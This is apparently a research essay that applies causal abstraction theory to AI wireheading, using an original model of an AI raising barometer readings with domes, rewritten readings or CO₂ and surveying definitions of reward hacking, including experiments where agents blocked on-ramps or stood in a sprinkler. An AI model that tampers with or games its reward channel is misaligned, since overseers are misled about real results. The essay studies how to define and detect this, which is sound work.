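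The choice of kernel can determine whether a model is good or useless. Suppose the people in the room open a window if and only if the room is warm, and a coarse model says that do(T = 30) makes them open it. The low-level variables behind T are the temperature of the room, the temperature of the air at the thermometer, and the reading. Heating the room sets all three to 30 degrees, whereas using the lighter leaves the room at 20. If the kernel assigns probability 1 to heating the room, the error for this intervention is 0. The error rises to about 0.07 if the lighter has probability 0.01, to about 0.56 if it has probability 0.5, and to 1, the largest possible value, if it has probability 1.

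A kernel therefore describes the behavior of whoever intervenes. An engineer could estimate one by watching how a building's caretakers change the temperature, and find that they never use lighters. The engineer could not use that kernel to predict how an AI system would act if it got its reward from the thermometer and was looking for the easiest way to raise the reading.

Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, use the Jensen–Shannon distance without a kernel. Both of their routes start from a low-level intervention, as in the worst-case error above. They take the worst case over all pairs of disjoint sets of high-level variables, one set to intervene on and the other to observe. A modeller may keep only the pairs that represent relevant interventions. Under this definition the lighter would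 count in full, however rarely anyone uses it. They needed an error of this kind to search for good abstractions automatically. In one application, they learned a map between models of coating electric vehicle batteries, so that laboratories in France and the UK could combine small, expensive datasets.

### Errors that add up

Modellers often simplify in stages, and they would like to check each stage against the one before it and not against the original. This is only safe if small errors in the stages guarantee a small error overall. Rischel and Weichwald show that a common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives no such guarantee. For a true distribution p and a predicted distribution q, it is

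KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

In their example, two air conditioners each have settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature also ranges from 1 to 100. In ordinary operation, every setting is equally likely. The probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n² if both units are at 100, to 1/n³ if only the first is at 100, and to 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting. High temperatures are therefore much more likely when both units are at 100.

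The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next also removes the influence of the first. Each new model matches the remaining probabilities as closely as possible. Rischel and Weichwald then compare the models' predictions for the intervention that sets both units to 100. The divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, which add up to about 0.61, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. The original gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1. Rischel and Weichwald put the final model's figure at 0.01%, but the distributions they state give about 1.2%, which is still far too low.

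This happens because KL divergence weights each mistake by the probability of the outcome in the more detailed of the two models. Under this intervention, the chance of a temperature of 4 or more is about 17% in the original model, 3.5% in the intermediate one and 0.035% in the final one. The second step makes these temperatures a hundred times rarer, but they are already unlikely in the intermediate model, so the mistake adds little to that step's divergence. It adds much more to the overall divergence, because these temperatures occur 17% of the time in the original model. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps can have arbitrarily small divergences while the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

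Under their own error measure, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the whole simplification has an error of 0.37, less than the sum of 0.42. They prove that the overall error never exceeds the sum. The proof relies on two properties of the Jensen–Shannon distance. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of their distances to any third. It also cannot grow when both distributions go through the same further process, such as a measurement function. One can therefore replace the final model with the intermediate one, and then the intermediate one with the original, inside the same chain of kernels and measurements, and each replacement adds at most its own error.

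This also helps to estimate a coarse model's distance from reality. If experiments show that a reference model is within 0.1 of the real system, and a simplified version is within 0.2 of the reference model, then the simplified version is within 0.3 of the real system. Nobody has to repeat the experiments for the simplified version, as long as its measurements and interventions are defined in terms of those of the reference model.

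Errors based on a metric can also compose, but the modeller has to check how much τ stretches distances. Beckers and colleagues show that if H is an exact abstraction of L, any high-level model within α of H has an error of at most α as an abstraction of L. If the modeller instead approximates the low-level model first and then abstracts it, the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the distances between the outcomes of the two low-level models. For example, if the distance between two states of the atmosphere is the largest difference in any one of 1,000 cells, k is at most 1 when τ averages the cells, but summing them can stretch the distance a thousandfold.

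### Who chooses the metric

Beckers and colleagues let the user choose how to measure the distance between two states of a model. In their example, the model has five variables, including gender and height, and the distance is a weighted combination of the differences in each variable. A researcher who doesn't care about gender can give it a weight of 0, and one who cares about gender but not height can give height a weight of 0. Beckers and colleagues admit that this choice makes a crucial difference to how good an abstraction appears to be. They also reject two measures that avoid the choice by counting differences between models without measuring how large they are. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ between two causal graphs, and the structural intervention distance counts the pairs (X, Y) for which setting X has a different effect on Y in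 the two models.

Rischel and Weichwald have two objections to leaving the choice of metric to the user. First, to choose a metric on the high-level variables, a modeller must decide how important those variables are, when the goal may be to find out whether they are worth having. Second, the choice requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and someone with that knowledge could judge the model directly by the actions it recommends. If nobody knows yet what the model is for, they argue, it is better to measure how closely it resembles the reference model in general.

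They give the Jensen–Shannon distance a concrete meaning with a game. A coin toss decides whether an experimenter carries out an intervention in the real world and measures the result, or draws a result from the model. A second player sees the intervention and the result, and states a probability that the result is real. With a suitable logarithmic score, the player's best possible average score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and reality. The error depends on how easily an observer can tell the model from reality, regardless of which differences matter to anyone.

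For measurement channels, this is a serious drawback. Suppose a barometer always reads 0.01 hectopascals too high, and the model records readings to two decimal places. An observer who knows the true pressure can always tell the reading from it, so the distance is 1. The distance is also 1 if the barometer reads 27 hectopascals too high. The error also depends on rounding. If the model recorded only whole hectopascals, the 0.01 discrepancy would usually disappear. A modeller who uses the Jensen–Shannon distance therefore still has to decide which differences matter, and makes part of that decision when choosing the measurement function.

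The objections to a user-chosen metric are also weaker here than in general. Designers who want higher air pressure chose that variable as their goal, rather than inventing it while simplifying a model. It comes with a unit, so they can say that an error of 0.01 hectopascals is harmless and one of 27 is not. The Jensen–Shannon distance is more useful where a goal has no natural scale, such as whether a human approves of an answer. Rischel and Weichwald treat it as only one possible choice, and note that the metric-based approach would also fit their framework, provided that the maps between levels never increase distances.

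### What a small error guarantees

An error is useful to a decision-maker if it limits how badly a decision can turn out. Let G(a) be the value of the goal after action a, and M(a) the value that the measurement channel shows. Suppose M(a) is within e of G(a) for every available action. Let a* be the action that is best for the goal, and let b be the action that makes the channel read highest. Then

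G(b) ≥ M(b) − e, because the channel is within e of the goal at b

M(b) − e ≥ M(a*) − e, because no action makes the channel read higher than b does

M(a*) − e ≥ G(a*) − 2e, because the channel is within e of the goal at a*

So G(b) ≥ G(a*) − 2e, and an agent that chooses by the channel loses at most 2e. This bound cannot be improved. Suppose e is 5 hectopascals. One action raises the pressure by 20 hectopascals, but the channel shows 15. Another raises it by 10.2, but the channel shows 15.1. The agent picks the second action and loses 9.8 hectopascals, just under the bound of 10.

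The guarantee depends on the words "every available action". Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, and the channel measures 999 of them correctly but overstates the remaining one by 100 hectopascals. The average error is only 0.1 hectopascals, but if no correctly measured action raises the reading by as much as 100, the agent will choose the mismeasured one. Because an optimizer searches for rare, large errors that barely change the average, only a worst-case error over the agent's own actions gives this kind of protection.

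The kernel-weighted error gives a weaker guarantee. If an agent chooses the high-level intervention with the best predicted result and lets the mechanism described by the kernel carry it out, the expected result is at most 2e worse than that of the best high-level intervention carried out by the same mechanism. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent also chooses how to carry out the intervention.

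A Jensen–Shannon error can be converted into a bound of this kind only with information about scale, which the metric that Rischel and Weichwald left out would provide. If the outcome always lies within a range of width R, then two distributions at a Jensen–Shannon distance of d have averages that differ by at most about 1.18 × R × d, by Pinsker's inequality. For pressures that can vary by 100 hectopascals, an error of 0.1 allows the averages to differ by nearly 12 hectopascals, and the loss from a decision to reach nearly 24.

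### Learning through an abstraction

So far the decision-maker has known exactly what the coarse model predicts, but researchers have also studied agents that must learn by trial and error. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards, and its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best action. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give the agent two causal models of the same problem. One is realistic but takes a lot of computation to run, like a detailed simulation of an epidemic, and the other is coarse but takes little.

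They measure two errors, each the largest over all actions. The interventional consistency error, e, is the distance between the coarse model's predicted rewards and the detailed model's rewards after abstraction by τ. The reward discrepancy, s, is the distance between the original rewards and the abstracted ones, which is how much τ itself distorts the reward. An action's average reward in the detailed model therefore differs from that of its coarse counterpart by at most s + e. By the same reasoning as above, the counterpart of the truly best action can fall short of the best coarse action by at most 2(s + e).

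This makes it safe to discard any coarse action that falls short by more. Their algorithm, AT-UCB, tries every coarse action equally often and discards the ones that look too poor. It then runs a standard bandit method, UCB, in the detailed model on the actions that remain. If the agent makes n′ trials in the coarse model at a cost of C each, and n trials in the detailed one, its expected regret is at most

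n′C + Σ (3Δ_a + 16 ln(n) / Δ_a) + 2Δ_max

Here Δ_a is the amount by which action a falls short of the best action on average, and Δ_max is the largest such shortfall. The sum runs over the suboptimal actions whose coarse counterparts are within 2(s + e) of the best coarse action. The bound is tighter than the usual one for UCB if coarse trials use few resources and few actions meet this condition.

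The result rests on strong assumptions. Random variation in the rewards must be limited (technically, 1-subgaussian), and the agent must make enough coarse trials. The number it needs depends on gaps between actions, which it doesn't know in advance. It also has to know s + e beforehand. Dyer and colleagues suggest that an expert may be able to supply a trustworthy upper limit, but they concede that this is unrealistic for black-box models. To learn the errors from experience, the agent would have to try every action in both models, because the errors are worst cases over all actions.

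They tested the algorithm on a simulated epidemic in ten communities of 100 people, where the agent could put one community into lockdown. The coarse version had four communities of 50 people and longer time steps. With a strict enough threshold for discarding actions, AT-UCB had less regret than UCB alone, and its advantage shrank as they relaxed the threshold. A strict threshold happened to suit this coarse model because the best real action corresponded to the best coarse one.

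There is also a limit on how well any agent can do when it has to act through an abstraction. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that cannot tell certain states of the environment apart, because an abstraction merges them. An agent plays K episodes of H steps each. Let η_R be the largest difference in reward between two merged states, and η_P the largest difference in where they lead. The "representation scale" of the abstraction is

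ε_rep = H η_R + ½ H² η_P

The second term grows with the square of the episode's length because errors about where an action leads accumulate over the remaining steps. With 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and both differences equal to 0.01, the scale is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, compared with a maximum total reward of 10.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, in the worst environments, every such agent has regret at least on the order of ε̄K + √(HXT), where ε̄ is a bound on the representation scale, X is the number of merged states and T = HK is the total number of steps. An existing algorithm comes close to this lower bound. Averaged over episodes, the square-root term, which comes from learning, shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience, while the ε̄K term, which comes from the abstraction, stays constant.

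This lower bound is for abstractions that merge states, not causal abstractions with an intervention map, so it applies to measurement channels only by analogy. Both studies also give the agent better reward information than Armstrong's weather example does. Kandemir and Çelikok's agents receive the true rewards even though they see the states only coarsely, and AT-UCB ends with trials in the detailed model, whose rewards can correct the coarse model's errors. An AI system whose only reward is the barometer reading gets no such correction.

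## Taking the reading for the goal, as an error of abstraction

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong writes that the abstract goal has "collapsed to the output of the measurement channel". Causal abstraction theory defines error exactly, so one might hope that wireheading is simply a large abstraction error. To test this, we need a system that contains both a goal and a channel and is small enough to work out by hand.

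### A thousand cells of air

The barometer model used from here on is an original construction and comes from no published work. It divides the atmosphere into 1,000 cells of equal size with pressures X₁ to X₁₀₀₀, and puts a barometer in each of the first ten. The weather sets every cell to 1,000 hectopascals (hPa), and each barometer's reading, B₁ to B₁₀, copies the pressure of its own cell. The goal G is the mean pressure of all the cells, and the measurement channel M is the mean reading:

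G = (X₁ + … + X₁₀₀₀) / 1,000

M = (B₁ + … + B₁₀) / 10, where each B copies the X of its cell

Apart from doing nothing, every action in the table raises M by 50 hPa.

| Action | G | M | M − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Add 50 hPa of air to every cell | 1,050 | 1,050 | 0 |
| Put domes over the 10 barometer cells and add 50 hPa inside | 1,000.5 | 1,050 | 49.5 |
| Extend the domes to 100 cells | 1,005 | 1,050 | 45 |
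| Extend the domes to 500 cells | 1,025 | 1,050 | 25 |
| Rewrite all ten readings | 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 |
| Add 50 hPa of CO₂ to every cell | 1,050 | 1,050 | 0 |
| The same, if G counts only breathable air | 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 |

Ten domes add 500 hPa to a sum over 1,000 cells, so the mean rises by only 0.5 hPa. If the domes cover m cells, including all the barometers, the difference between M and G is 50 × (1 − m/1,000) hPa. It shrinks linearly as the domes grow and reaches zero when they enclose the planet, which matches the smooth transition Armstrong described. This assumes the extra air comes from outside the model. If the AI pumped it out of the other 990 cells instead, G would stay at 1,000 hPa and the difference would be 50 hPa, the same as for rewritten readings.

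The last two rows describe the same action under two different goals. CO₂ would make up nearly 5% of the air, more than a hundred times its present share. If the designers meant the pressure of breathable air, which here excludes the added CO₂, the barometer readings overstate success by 50 hPa.

### A coarse model that is right about falsified readings

The designers represent a working channel with a coarse model that has two variables, G and M, and one arrow, from G to M. The weather determines G, and M = G. The abstraction map τ turns each detailed state of the atmosphere into the two averages.

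Suppose the AI overwrites all ten readings with 1,050. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule for translating interventions, this counts as do(M = 1,050), because it fixes the mean reading and leaves the cells free to take any values. The coarse model predicts that G stays at 1,000 while M becomes 1,050. The detailed model gives the same result, so the abstraction error is 0.

The most blatant wireheading in the table therefore causes no abstraction error. The coarse model represents it correctly, as an intervention on M that cuts the arrow from G. Someone who trusts the reading afterwards will be wrong about the atmospheric pressure by 50 hPa, but abstraction error doesn't measure that mistake.

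### One set of domes, three verdicts

With the small domes, the result depends on how one describes the intervention.

An intervention could set the pressures of all 1,000 cells, with the ten that affect the readings at 1,050 and the rest at 1,000. This fixes the mean, so it counts as do(G = 1,000.5), and the coarse model predicts a reading of 1,000.5, but the actual reading is 1,050. If distance is the largest difference in either variable, the worst-case formula of Beckers and colleagues gives an error of 49.5 for this intervention, so the collapse does appear here as an abstraction error. As with total cholesterol, "set the mean to 1,000.5" has no definite effect on M, because M depends on only ten of the cells.

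Changing the coarse equation to M = G + 24.75 would halve this error. The new model would be wrong by 24.75 hPa about the domes, about air added everywhere and about an idle AI, but never by more. Nobody would want it, because M = G describes what the barometers are for, and fitting the AI's misbehaviour more closely doesn't improve that description.

But the AI sets only ten cells, and the weather determines the rest. Described that way, the domes are a partial intervention on G. Suppose every pressure must lie between 900 and 1,100 hPa. With ten cells at 1,050, the mean could still be anything from 901.5 to 1,099.5. No intervention in the coarse model confines G to a range, so the domes have no counterpart there and the error formula doesn't apply to them.

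If pressures could be any real numbers, the domes would count as the empty intervention, as does any partial intervention on an unbounded average. A coarse model that is correct for an idle AI would then predict 1,000 for both variables, and its prediction for the reading would be off by 50.

| Description of the intervention | What it counts as | Predicted G and M | Actual G and M | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
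| Readings: all ten set to 1,050 | do(M = 1,050) | 1,000 and 1,050 | 1,000 and 1,050 | 0 |
| Domes: all 1,000 cells set | do(G = 1,000.5) | 1,000.5 and 1,000.5 | 1,000.5 and 1,050 | 49.5 |
| Domes: ten cells set, bounded pressures | No counterpart | None | 1,000.5 and 1,050 | Undefined |
| Domes: ten cells set, unbounded pressures | Doing nothing | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000.5 and 1,050 | 50 |

Pressure cannot fall below zero, so the last row is physically impossible, and ten cells at 1,050 keep the mean at 10.5 or more. But modellers often use unbounded variables for convenience, and whether building domes counts as doing anything would depend on that choice.

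It is also not obvious that one should list all the cells, because the two descriptions agree only in one kind of weather. If the pressure outside the domes drops to 980 hPa, the real mean is 980.7, whereas an intervention on all 1,000 cells would have held it at 1,000.5. The ten-cell description is accurate, but it has no translation in the coarse model.

### Two maps of the same atmosphere

Armstrong's word "collapsed" suggests an even coarser model, in which M is the only variable. An agent that gets its reward from the barometers needs no other variable. The map τ now returns the mean reading and ignores the cells.

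Building the domes sets cells but not readings, so under Beckers and Halpern's translation rule it leaves M free and counts as no intervention. This problem goes away if each action is described by the complete state it produces, cells and readings together, because a complete low-level state always translates into a complete high-level state. Building the domes, adding air everywhere, adding CO₂ and rewriting the readings then all count as do(M = 1,050). In each case the model correctly predicts that M will be 1,050, so it has no error.

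This one-variable model is trivial, but it is never wrong about M, and errors arise only when someone takes its variable to be G. The same atmosphere has two abstraction maps, τ_G, which averages the cells, and τ_M, which averages the readings. Each has its own faithful coarse model. The maps agree when the weather is uniform and nobody interferes, but they differ by 49.5 hPa under the small domes.

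On this interpretation, Armstrong's collapse is the use of τ_M where the designers meant τ_G. The error is a mismatch between these two abstractions, and even a careful check of either one against the atmosphere would not reveal it.

### The goal-channel gap

This suggests measuring the disagreement directly. For a set I of interventions and a context u, let the goal-channel gap be

gap(I) = max over i in I of | τ_M(L(u, i)) − τ_G(L(u, i)) |

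where L(u, i) is the state of the detailed model after intervention i. If the weather can vary, the maximum also runs over a stated set of contexts. The formula resembles the abstraction error, with a second summary of the same state in place of the coarse model's prediction. It needs no coarse model and no intervention map, so partial interventions cause no difficulty. In steady weather the domes have a gap of 49.5 whether one describes them by ten cells or by a thousand, and the rewritten readings have a gap of 50.

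G and M must share a unit, or someone must supply a conversion. For a yes-or-no goal, such as whether an apricot is on a plate, the gap can only be 0 or 1. The gap also depends heavily on the set I. If I contains every way of setting the cells between 900 and 1,100 hPa, the gap is 198 in the worst case, where the barometer cells are at 1,100 and all the others are at 900. That figure reflects where the barometers are and would be the same if no AI existed.

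Armstrong's condition that the channel "will fail" to measure G after the manipulation can now be made exact. The designers state a set of ordinary interventions and contexts, and a tolerance. The channel measures G if the gap over that set is within the tolerance, and a manipulation makes it fail if the gap afterwards is greater. Suppose that in ordinary weather the cells vary independently with a standard deviation of 8 hPa. The mean of ten cells then typically differs from the mean of all 1,000 by about 2.5 hPa, so a tolerance of 10 hPa would rarely cause a false alarm. If we ignore that noise, the gap exceeds the tolerance until the growing domes cover 800 cells. This cut-off is exact, but it depends on the tolerance the designers choose.

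The sign of the difference matters too, so the relevant quantity for wireheading is M − G, not its absolute value. Suppose the AI adds 50 hPa to the 990 cells that have no barometers. G rises to 1,049.5 while M stays at 1,000. The gap is 49.5, exactly as for the small domes, but the AI has done nearly all of its job and received no credit. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about their own definition of reward hacking, which also treats both directions alike. They worry much less about complex behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward than about the reverse, because an agent that optimizes the proxy is unlikely to find the former. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

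*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a similar quantity. It defines a "reward gap" as the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given state and action, and averages its absolute value over the states and actions that a policy visits. That average can be close to zero for an AI that has never built a dome, and it rises once the AI has learned to build them. The average therefore covers only what the policy has done, whereas a maximum over available interventions also covers what could still happen.

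In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, which they learn from human preferences between pairs of behaviours. They call a proxy "overly optimistic" if it is never below the true reward, and suggest that most known examples of reward hacking involve such proxies. Their method therefore favours corrections that lower the reward for bad behaviour over ones that raise it for good behaviour. For the small domes, the right correction would be −49.5.

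### A gap without a narrow channel

The guarantee derived earlier limits the loss of an agent that chooses by the reading to twice the gap over all its available actions, so the loss is small if the gap is small. The definition therefore captures something designers have reason to care about, but it covers only the part of Armstrong's definition that says the channel fails to measure G.

For designers who want breathable air, filling the atmosphere with CO₂ and rewriting the readings both have a gap of 50. Armstrong tells the two cases apart by their scale, but the formula doesn't include scale. It subtracts two numbers computed from the final state, and those numbers don't show whether the AI changed ten dials or a thousand cells of air.

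Choosing a different G doesn't help. If the goal is mean pressure, the CO₂ has no gap, but only because that goal leaves out what is wrong with the CO₂.

### Hacking as a reversed ranking

Definitions of reward hacking, the broader failure, might be expected to supply the missing condition. Skalse and colleagues compare the rankings that two reward functions give to policies (rules for choosing actions). Write J_G(π) for the expected value of the goal under policy π, and J_M(π) for the expected reading. G and M are "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ such that

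J_G(π) < J_G(π′) and J_M(π) > J_M(π′)

In other words, π is worse for the goal but gets the higher reading.

Doing nothing, adding 50 hPa everywhere and building the ten small domes are three policies in the barometer model. Their values are 1,000, 1,050 and 1,000.5 for G, and 1,000, 1,050 and 1,050 for M. The domes give the same reading as the honest work of adding 50 hPa everywhere, but the reading never reverses the order of two policies, so G and M are unhackable on this set. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a "simplification" of the true reward. It can only turn differences into ties, "collapsing distinctions between policies", which is a more literal collapse than Armstrong's.

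It is also fragile, because the pair becomes hackable once we include a fourth policy that adds air everywhere with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. This policy has an expected value of 1,045 for both G and M. The domes score higher on the reading M, with 1,050, but much lower on the goal G, with 1,000.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. Suppose the policy set contains an open set, which means roughly that an agent can adjust its action probabilities a little in any direction. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state.

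They found that unhackable pairs with different rankings always exist on finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Along a line, every non-constant linear reward function steadily rises or falls, so any two of them rank the policies identically or in opposite orders.

Hackability depends on whether the reading and the goal rank policies differently, while the goal-channel gap measures how far apart their values are. Barometers that always read 27 hPa too high have a gap of 27 hPa but never reverse a ranking, so an agent that maximizes the reading would do no harm. A gap of e over the available policies does limit the harm, since no reversal can then lower G by more than 2e. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser definition that ignores reversals below some threshold ε, and a gap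 of at most ε/2 would be enough to satisfy it.

Neither the strict version nor the loose one includes a condition on narrowness. Suppose the designers want breathable air, and the AI can add either 49 hPa of ordinary air everywhere or 50 hPa of CO₂ everywhere. The CO₂ gives a higher reading than the air (1,050 against 1,049) but does worse on the goal (1,000 against 1,049). If the AI could build ten small domes instead of adding CO₂, the ranking would reverse in the same way, with a goal value of 1,000.5 instead of 1,000.

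The omission is deliberate. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could forbid all tampering if the state recorded the effects of tampering. In the barometer model, that would mean rewarding the mean pressure of all 1,000 cells. Designers with ten barometers can't do this, so they need a measurement channel.

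An agent with the right goal can also build domes if its world model is too coarse. For example, it might want G but plan with a model in which pumping air around the barometers raises the pressure everywhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition of hackability to this case. It calls two models of an environment "exploitable" if switching between them reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. It proves that any such reversal can be reproduced by changing the reward function instead of the model, though the converse fails. We therefore can't tell from a reversed ranking whether an agent has the wrong goal or the wrong beliefs.

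### Hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability far too strict a test for a reasonable proxy, and set two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. It should distinguish reasonable proxies from reward functions that were bad from the start. An agent trained on the true reward multiplied by −1 will get bad results, but it hasn't hacked anything. The definition should also specify how low the true reward must fall, since a mediocre result isn't necessarily hacking.

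They meet both requirements by using a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A proxy is "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less of the true reward than the base policy does.

Barometers pass the first part easily. Suppose that under the base policy, mean atmospheric pressure varies from day to day around 1,000 hPa with a standard deviation of 10 hPa, and the mean reading differs from the true mean by about 2.5 hPa, as before. The correlation between the two is then 0.97.

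The second part of the definition classifies wireheading oddly. If the base policy is to leave the weather alone, its average G is 1,000. Building the small domes raises the average to 1,000.5, so it isn't reward hacking. Rewriting all the readings isn't reward hacking either, because it leaves G at 1,000 and the definition requires a lower value. But if the base policy is a human crew that raises the pressure everywhere by 20 hPa, both manipulations are reward hacking, and so is the CO₂ if the designers want breathable air. The classification changes only because the base policy does. In both cases it is independent of what the AI did to the channel.

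The reading can stay perfectly correlated with the mean pressure and still exaggerate the AI's success. If the weather is steady and the AI tries different amounts of extra pressure, p, in its ten domes, the reading rises by p and the mean pressure by p/100. The exaggeration is a hundredfold and the gap grows with p, but the correlation stays perfect because it doesn't depend on scale.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments, two of which show how much it covers. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was the negative of total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block a highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded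 it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. Its true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

Both are reward hacking under the definition, and that seems right. But only the sprinkler case resembles wireheading, because the robot changes how the tomatoes look and leaves them dry. The cars don't interfere with any measurement. Average speed really does go up, but it was the wrong goal.

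Laidlaw and colleagues also reject definitions that require a proxy to stay within a constant of the true reward, because they found that in realistic cases the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states. This would be a good objection to using the goal-channel gap to decide which proxies are acceptable everywhere. It has less force against a gap measured over a stated set of interventions, because that gap can be small in ordinary operation and enormous outside it.

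Correlation under a base policy has the same limit. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. They point out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in states and actions that the base policy never visits, where it can be arbitrarily low. So a correlation of 0.97 in ordinary weather does not constrain the true reward in an atmosphere with ten pressurized domes in it, if the base policy never built any.

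*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) criticizes both definitions for a different reason. We can't tell whether a policy does harm just from knowing that two reward functions are hackable. Nor can we tell from the policy falling short of a base policy, because the base policy can be chosen freely and may be very good, and a single threshold can't distinguish a slight shortfall from a severe one. The paper counts a result as detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened with no agent.

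By that standard the small domes do no harm, since they leave the atmosphere 0.5 hPa closer to what the designers wanted. An agent can take over a measurement completely without making the world worse, so harm can't be the missing condition either. The AI changes 10 cells with the small domes and 1,000 with the CO₂, but none of these definitions includes that difference.

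## Ways to define "narrow"

A definition of "narrow" has to turn the difference between changing 10 cells and changing 1,000 into a number. Armstrong's only guidance is that the measuring system should be "much smaller" than the property it measures, and there are several ways to measure size in a causal model. Five are worth testing:

- Count: how many low-level variables determine M, compared with how many determine G.
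- Extent: the share of the variables making up G that the manipulation changes.
- Information loss: how much M leaves out about the detailed state of the world.
- Redundancy: how many separate parts of the world also show the change that M reports.
- Improbability: how unlikely the manipulation is as a way of reaching the goal.

Researchers developed the concepts of information loss, redundancy and improbability for other purposes, and no published work seems to use any of the five to define a narrow channel. The calculations below are therefore original.

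A good measure should agree with Armstrong that the rewritten counter, the threatened humans and the small domes are narrow, and that the planetary dome and the CO₂ are not. It should also handle teaching to the test, which Armstrong does not usually count as wireheading. Another useful test case is a lever that adds 50 hPa of ordinary air to every cell in the atmosphere. An AI that pulls this lever has done exactly what the designers wanted.

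### What the AI touches and what it changes

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong doesn't specify in advance which part of the world is the channel. It could be the counter, the wire, the humans' statements, the barometers or the air immediately around them. In each case, only a few values determine the reward: one number if the AI rewrites the counter, three statements if three officials decide what goes onto the wire, and ten readings in the ordinary case. By comparison, 1,000 cells determine G.

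But the count describes only the channel. Ten readings determine M whether the AI builds small domes, builds a planetary dome or releases CO₂, so the ratio is 1% in each case. The count can also fail for human channels. If the reward came from a worldwide vote, a billion statements would determine M, which is a million times the number of cells. The channel would therefore not count as narrow, even though an AI that frightened the voters would leave the air unchanged.

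Counting the variables that the AI sets distinguishes the small domes (10 cells) from adding air everywhere (1,000 cells), but it fails for the lever. The AI pulls the lever by setting a single variable, so by this count the lever is narrower than the domes, even though it changes the whole atmosphere.

How many variables an AI touches also depends on the model. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, points out that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables the model includes. If the model has a variable for the lever, the AI sets only that variable and the equations determine the values of the 1,000 cells, but without it, the AI sets all 1,000 cells at once.

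Experiments may not settle which description is correct. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B and predicts that fixing B at 5 will leave A varying as before. Omar does something that fixes B at 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well. If she counts an action as an intervention on B only when A behaves as she predicted, no experiment can prove her wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues list four desirable properties of a rule for matching real actions to interventions in a model, and prove that every rule with all four is circular in this way.

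A measure of narrowness can avoid this dispute by counting the differences between the state of the world after the action and the state it would have been in otherwise. We don't have to separate the differences the AI made directly from those that followed from them.

### How much of the goal changes

Extent is the percentage of variables that change, counting only those that make up G. It is 1% for the small domes, 10% when they cover 100 cells, 50% when they cover 500, and 100% for the planetary dome and the lever. It is 0% for the rewritten counter and the threatened officials because the air doesn't change.

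The extent counts only G's own variables, so it can stay small even when the AI changes the world enormously. If an AI strip-mined a continent to get steel for its ten domes, the only part of G it manipulated would still be the air around the barometers, and the extent would still be 1%.

For the CO₂, the extent is 100% if a cell counts as changed whenever anything in it changes, including its composition. This is the result Armstrong wanted, but it depends on treating the contents of each cell as a single variable, which causes a problem discussed below.

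Teaching to the test falls in between. Suppose a syllabus contains 200 equally important skills and the exam tests 40 of them. Drilling raises pupils' mastery of those 40 by 30 percentage points and does nothing for the rest. The exam score rises by 30 points and average mastery of the syllabus rises by 6, so the extent is 20%. If the school instead obtains the answers and has pupils memorize them, the score can rise just as much with an extent close to 0%. This is presumably one of the extreme cases that Armstrong was willing to call wireheading.

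### How much the reading leaves out

Intuitively, a narrow channel lets little information through. Work on learning causal abstractions offers a way to measure this. A coarse model with one variable that can take only one value has an abstraction error of 0, because it has only one possible outcome. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) therefore adds a penalty for lost information. It spreads the probability of each coarse state evenly over the detailed states that the coarse state could stand for. The information loss is the Jensen–Shannon distance between this reconstruction and the true distribution. In the paper's example, removing environmental stress from a model that also includes smoking and cancer gives an abstraction error of 0 but an information loss of about 0.44.

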